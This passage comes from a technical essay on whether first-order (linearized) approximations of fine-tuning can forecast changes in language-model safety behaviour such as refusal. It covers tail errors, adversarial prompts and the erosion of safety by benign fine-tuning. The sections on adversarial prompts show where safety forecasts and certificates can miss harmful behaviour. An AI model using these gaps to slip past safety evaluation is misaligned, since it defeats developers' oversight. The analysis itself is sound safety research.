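A better test of the premise is to apply only part of an update. If the logits change linearly along the update, applying a small fraction α of it should produce a divergence proportional to α². Shiromani counted an update as passing at a given fraction if the ratio of the divergence to α² stayed between 0.7 and 1.43 times its starting value on both test texts. Ten of 12 DPO and reinforcement learning updates passed at full size. The other two passed at 30%. They were the DPO update of the chat model Tülu-3-8B and ProRL, an unusually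 long reinforcement learning run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The supervised updates of Olmo-3 passed only up to 3%.

This is good evidence that most preference training stays close to the range where a first-order approximation works. But the divergence measures only the size of the change in probabilities, so the approximation could pass this test and still get the direction wrong. The texts were also encyclopedia articles and simple mathematics rather than requests that a model should refuse. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) compares predicted and actual logits, but only for single updates. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the first-order prediction was close up to a step size of 0.01 and failed at 0.1.

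A weight update can have nonlinear effects even if it is sparse or concentrated in a few directions. In the a·b·x example, changing two weights is enough. Two other findings therefore don't support linearity. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning and DPO changed only 5 to 30% of the weights in ten models. Rounding accounts for some of the unchanged weights. When Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of a released model and stored the result in the same 16-bit format, about 48% of the weights were identical to their starting values, as in the release. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning updates also concentrate in fewer directions than supervised ones.

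Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, assume the tangent-kernel approximation to explain why DPO updates are sparse. In their linearized model, as training continues, the direction of the update approaches a combination of the few preference pairs that are hardest to get right. Their experiments, on models with up to 9 billion weights, support the predicted sparsity but don't test the linearization. The theory describes a limit in which the DPO loss goes to zero, which requires the linearized model's weights to move infinitely far. A first-order approximation around θ0 can't be expected to hold at that distance.

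### Straight paths and linear outputs

The weights can also follow a nearly straight path during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. In 12 runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, they fitted a line to each weight as a function of the training step. The median R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was between 0.73 and 0.87 for the weights and between 0.73 and 0.84 for the log-probabilities of individual tokens. A supervised run scored 0.43 for the weights and 0.34 for the log-probabilities, but its learning rate was a thousand times higher than in most of the other runs, which may account for some of the difference.

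A network's outputs can change nonlinearly even when its weights follow a straight path. In the a·b·x example, if a and b both rise steadily from 1 to 2, the path is straight, but the output is (1 + t)²x as t goes from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues make the same point about a single layer, whose output is its weights multiplied by its input. When the weights and input both change steadily, the output contains a t² term, which was small in the layer they examined.

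The token measurements are more relevant, but a high R² over time is still a weak test. A line fitted to (1 + t)² between t = 0 and t = 1 has an R² of 0.99, yet extrapolating from the initial slope misses a third of the total change. An accurate tangent-kernel approximation also doesn't imply that outputs change in a straight line over time, because a linearized model's outputs level off as its errors shrink. And a straight path can lead to a worse model. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 42% to 32%, while the median R² of the weights stayed at 0.84.

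They also used this straightness to forecast later weights by extending the line through the weights at steps 0 and 300. Along that line, accuracy on the competition problems improved up to about step 900 and then declined. The result is impressive, but the method needs the first 300 steps of the run, so it can't forecast the effect of training that hasn't begun. The weights also stopped moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when a model's answers lose most of their variety.

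Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even if it starts in a safe direction, because its path through weight space can bend. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where fine-tuning starts at right angles to the directions that most affect a model's safe answers, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns it towards them. The paper proves that, early in training, the drift along these directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power. At the fourth-power rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

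This is a failure only of forecasts from the first step, though the paper presents it as a failure of first-order methods. The same thing can happen in an exactly linear model. Suppose two training outputs have gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1), and both start at 0 with a target of 1. The first step moves the weights in the direction (3, 0), so the second weight doesn't change. But this step raises the first output twice as fast as the second, so the second example soon has the larger error and pulls the second weight down. Training ends at (2/3, −1/3), which the kernel formula for the whole run would have predicted exactly.

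### Training data that the model writes

In some safety training, the developer knows the data in advance. Ren describes a popular form of DPO that trains on a fixed dataset collected beforehand. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) points out that in many pipelines the annotators rank answers written by a model, but those answers are also fixed if the model wrote them all before training began.

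In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so errors in predicting its early behaviour lead to errors in predicting its later data. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is the logit for refusing a request. The model is then exactly linear in its weight, and its kernel never changes. Let p be the probability of refusing. If we train on refusals that someone else wrote, the logit rises at the rate 1 − p. If we instead reward the model for its own refusals, it can learn only from the ones it writes, and the average rate is p(1 − p). GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which makes the rate √(p(1 − p)).

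| Starting refusal rate | Time to reach 50%: refusals supplied | Time to reach 50%: simple reinforcement learning | Time to reach 50%: GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | 108 | 19.7 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 57 | 13.7 |

Mistaking a refusal rate of 1% for 2% hardly affects the forecast for supervised training, but for simple reinforcement learning it nearly halves the predicted time to reach 50% refusal. At time 57, the predicted refusal rate is 50%, but the actual rate is 2.2%.

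One reply is that the starting model may already supply the data that matters. Wang and colleagues prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the starting model's correct answers. A developer could then sample answers once and forecast the whole run from them. But the proof assumes lazy training, which is the assumption in dispute. Their measurements can't settle the dispute either, because they tracked the log-probabilities of answers the original model had written, not how the model's new answers changed. A developer could also have the linearized model write its own answers and train on those. This would include the feedback from changing answers, but errors in the forecast would also carry into later training data.

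### From logits to behaviour

When a model samples its answers at random, the probability of each answer is a smooth function of the logits, and so is the overall rate of misbehaviour. For a single token, a small error in the logits therefore causes a small error in the rate. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and we predict that the logit for refusing is 0.01 higher than the logit for complying when it is really 0.01 lower. The predicted refusal rate is then wrong by half a percentage point.

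Some developers instead have the model always pick the most likely token, so that its answers are repeatable. The same error of 0.02 then changes the model from always refusing to always complying.

Errors also add up over long answers, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. An error of 0.02 nats per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens, which changes the probability by a factor of about 7.4. Over 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 500 million. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would mostly cancel, and the typical factor would be only 1.2 over 100 tokens and 1.9 over 1,000. But there is no strong reason to expect cancellation, since all the errors come from the same weight change. In the a·b·x example, the missing term has the same sign whenever both weights move in the same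 direction.

An average error per token can also hide a large error at one important token. In Shiromani's measurements, 1% of the token positions accounted for 11 to 44% of an update's total effect. Wang and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" were among those whose log-probabilities changed most during reinforcement learning. A line of reasoning can change direction at these words, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the direction it takes.

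The problem may be less serious for refusals than these numbers suggest. Whether a model will refuse is often clear from its first few words, so forecasting those words might be enough. This early forecast is less useful when the model reasons at length before answering, or when an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful later. Nadaf's experiments also showed that a good forecast of the log-probabilities of fixed answers can fail to predict what the model writes.

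### Rare and adversarial prompts

The linearized model makes a prediction for any prompt, but there is usually no evidence that its predictions for unusual prompts are accurate.

A correlation of 0.8, about what Nadaf found, leaves 36% of the variance unexplained and doesn't specifically measure accuracy in the tail. Suppose we forecast how badly a model will behave on each of many prompts, the forecasts have this correlation with the actual results, and both are normally distributed. If we examine the 1% of prompts with the worst forecasts, we still miss about 28% of the prompts whose actual results are in the worst 0.1%.

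Real errors can be concentrated in a small group of prompts. Suppose the forecast had a correlation of 0.8 with the actual results on 99% of prompts and −0.8 on the remaining 1%, with the same mean and spread in both groups. The overall correlation would be 0.784, so hardly anyone would notice that the forecast was systematically wrong on the small group. If that group consisted of adversarial prompts, the forecast would be actively misleading about safety.

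Some evidence suggests that safety on unusual prompts can change abruptly. Springer and colleagues review a study in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less likely to refuse adversarial prompts after only five steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. They also cite reports of models that remained stable for several steps and then failed quickly. These findings show that harmless training data does not guarantee harmless effects, and that a forecast needs to be tested on the prompts that matter for safety. They do not show that a linear forecast would have missed the change.

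Shiromani's ratio to a random update varies a lot even between ordinary texts. For Tülu-3's reinforcement learning update, it was 1,476 on simple mathematics and 112 on encyclopedia text.

A developer can partly address this problem by including known attacks among the test prompts, but attackers search for prompts after training and keep the ones that work. If the forecast's errors follow a normal distribution and an attacker can try a million prompts, the largest error in the attacker's favour will be about 4.9 standard deviations, so the extreme errors matter much more than the average error.

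### Results at larger scale

The infinite-width theory gives some reason to expect larger models to train more lazily, and several studies have taken measurements on models much larger than RoBERTa. Shiromani tested models with up to 8 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues went up to 32 billion. But these studies measured how much probabilities changed and how straight the paths were, and didn't compare the linearized model's predictions with the trained model's answers.

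*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports first-order errors of under 0.1% for CodeLlama-34B, but these errors seem to come from experiments that changed the examples in the prompt and left the weights fixed. The approximation was linear in the numerical representation of the prompt, so its accuracy is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

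The effect of a given weight change in larger models is also unclear. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion weights in the same way and compared them after their weights had moved by the same relative amount. The ratio of the update's effect to that of a random update was 4 to 6 times as large in the bigger model for supervised fine-tuning and 1.1 to 2.7 times as large for DPO. The released models had even higher ratios than these runs, partly because of their training recipes. In a smaller model, combining the released loss function with a large batch size had a much greater effect than using either alone. A result from a small model with a simple recipe may therefore not generalize, even if size itself makes no difference.

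A direct test seems to need little compute. Shiromani's method computes the first-order change in the logits exactly, and it took about 1.2 minutes on one GPU to process roughly 50,000 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model. Someone could use it for a post-hoc linearization of a safety-trained model and compare the predicted logits with the real ones on harmful, harmless and adversarial requests. There appears to be no published test of this kind on a large model.

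### How accurate a forecast has to be

**Choosing what to test** requires the least accuracy, because the developer then tests the real model. In the example with normal distributions, testing the 1% of prompts with the worst forecasts finds about 72% of the worst 0.1% of prompts, while testing a random 1% finds about 1% of them. The example's correlation of 0.8, though inadequate as a guarantee, is very useful here as long as the developer also tests some prompts that are forecast to be safe.

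The overlap score of Springer and colleagues could serve this purpose. It estimates how much a weight change disturbs the model's safe answers, using curvature measured before fine-tuning. They fully fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, on seven datasets, and the score mostly separated the datasets that made the models more harmful from the benign ones. It did not work reliably with LoRA. The calculation uses the weights after fine-tuning, although they describe the score as needing only the dataset and the original model's curvature. The score could therefore help a developer decide how thoroughly to test a finished model, but not whether to train it.

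**Ranking training data** requires the forecast to put examples in roughly the right order. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) derives a cheap score for the damage that an example does to safety. Let θ_ref be the original weights, θ_target the weights of a second model, and θ′ the weights after one step of training on example z from θ_ref. To first order,

(θ′ − θ_ref) · (θ_target − θ_ref) ≈ η [L(z, θ_ref) − L(z, θ_target)]

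If the second model is no longer safe, training on an example that it predicts better than the original model does will push the original towards the unsafe model. The right-hand side can be computed from each model's loss on the example, without gradients. The error grows with the square of the distance between the two models, so the score is most reliable when they are close together.

Scores for single examples can still mislead when examples interact. Zhang and colleagues predicted a model's performance from the set of tasks it had trained on. On image classification and modular arithmetic, adding up the tasks' separate effects left three to four times as much error as a method that allows for interactions. A developer can check a ranking by removing the examples and retraining. This check matters because filtering by gradients helped in experiments by Reddy and colleagues, but deletion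 did little in those by Luo and colleagues.

**Certifying that a behaviour is absent** is far more demanding. Random testing needs about 3 million answers without the behaviour to show with 95% confidence that it occurs in less than one answer in a million, and the result applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. High average accuracy is not enough for a linear forecast to replace this testing, because a certificate needs a limit on the forecast's error for every prompt it covers.

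### What a proved bound would need

A proved bound could supply that limit. The simplest one is

|f(x; θ) − f_lin(x; θ)| ≤ ½ M ‖θ − θ0‖²

where M is the fastest rate at which the output's gradient changes anywhere between θ0 and the trained weights. Take f to be the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying. If the linearized model puts this difference at 3 and the bound is 1, the true difference is at least 2. With only these two answers available, the model complies at most 12% of the time. If M is valid for every prompt, the bound covers rare and adversarial prompts as well, which no average can do.

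Nobody appears to have measured such an M for a language model, or the constants in the bounds of Afzal and colleagues. Nor does anyone appear to have measured how strongly curvature steers training towards safety-critical directions, which Springer and colleagues say would take too much compute. The theorem of Wang and colleagues needs three unmeasured constants: how fast the gradients of an answer's log-probability change, how large they can be, and how far from θ0 the assumptions hold. The second constant could be very large, because the log-probability of a long answer is a sum over its tokens, and the theorem's bound depends exponentially on this constant.

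*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) presents a method that measures some kinds of curvature in fewer than ten forward passes and works on a model with 7 billion weights. The method can also measure how one loss curves along an update made for another, so a developer could examine a safety loss along the path of ordinary fine-tuning. But it measures the curvature of an average loss in one direction, whereas M has to cover the worst prompt. Curvature can also grow during training, as it did in that model, so a value measured at θ0 may be too low later. Random perturbations would be even less reliable for estimating M, because trained updates affect the outputs much more strongly.

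Another approach is to force the approximation to hold. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that a large enough β, which keeps the model close to where it started, makes the errors of local approximations to DPO and to reinforcement learning from human feedback arbitrarily small. As with the distance penalty of Afzal and colleagues, a model held this close may learn too little to start refusing requests it used to comply with.

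A proof that the approximation error is small would guarantee that the trained model behaves like its linearized version, but someone would still have to show that the linearized version is safe on every prompt. This may be no easier than proving that the network itself is safe, because the linearized version is still nonlinear in its inputs.
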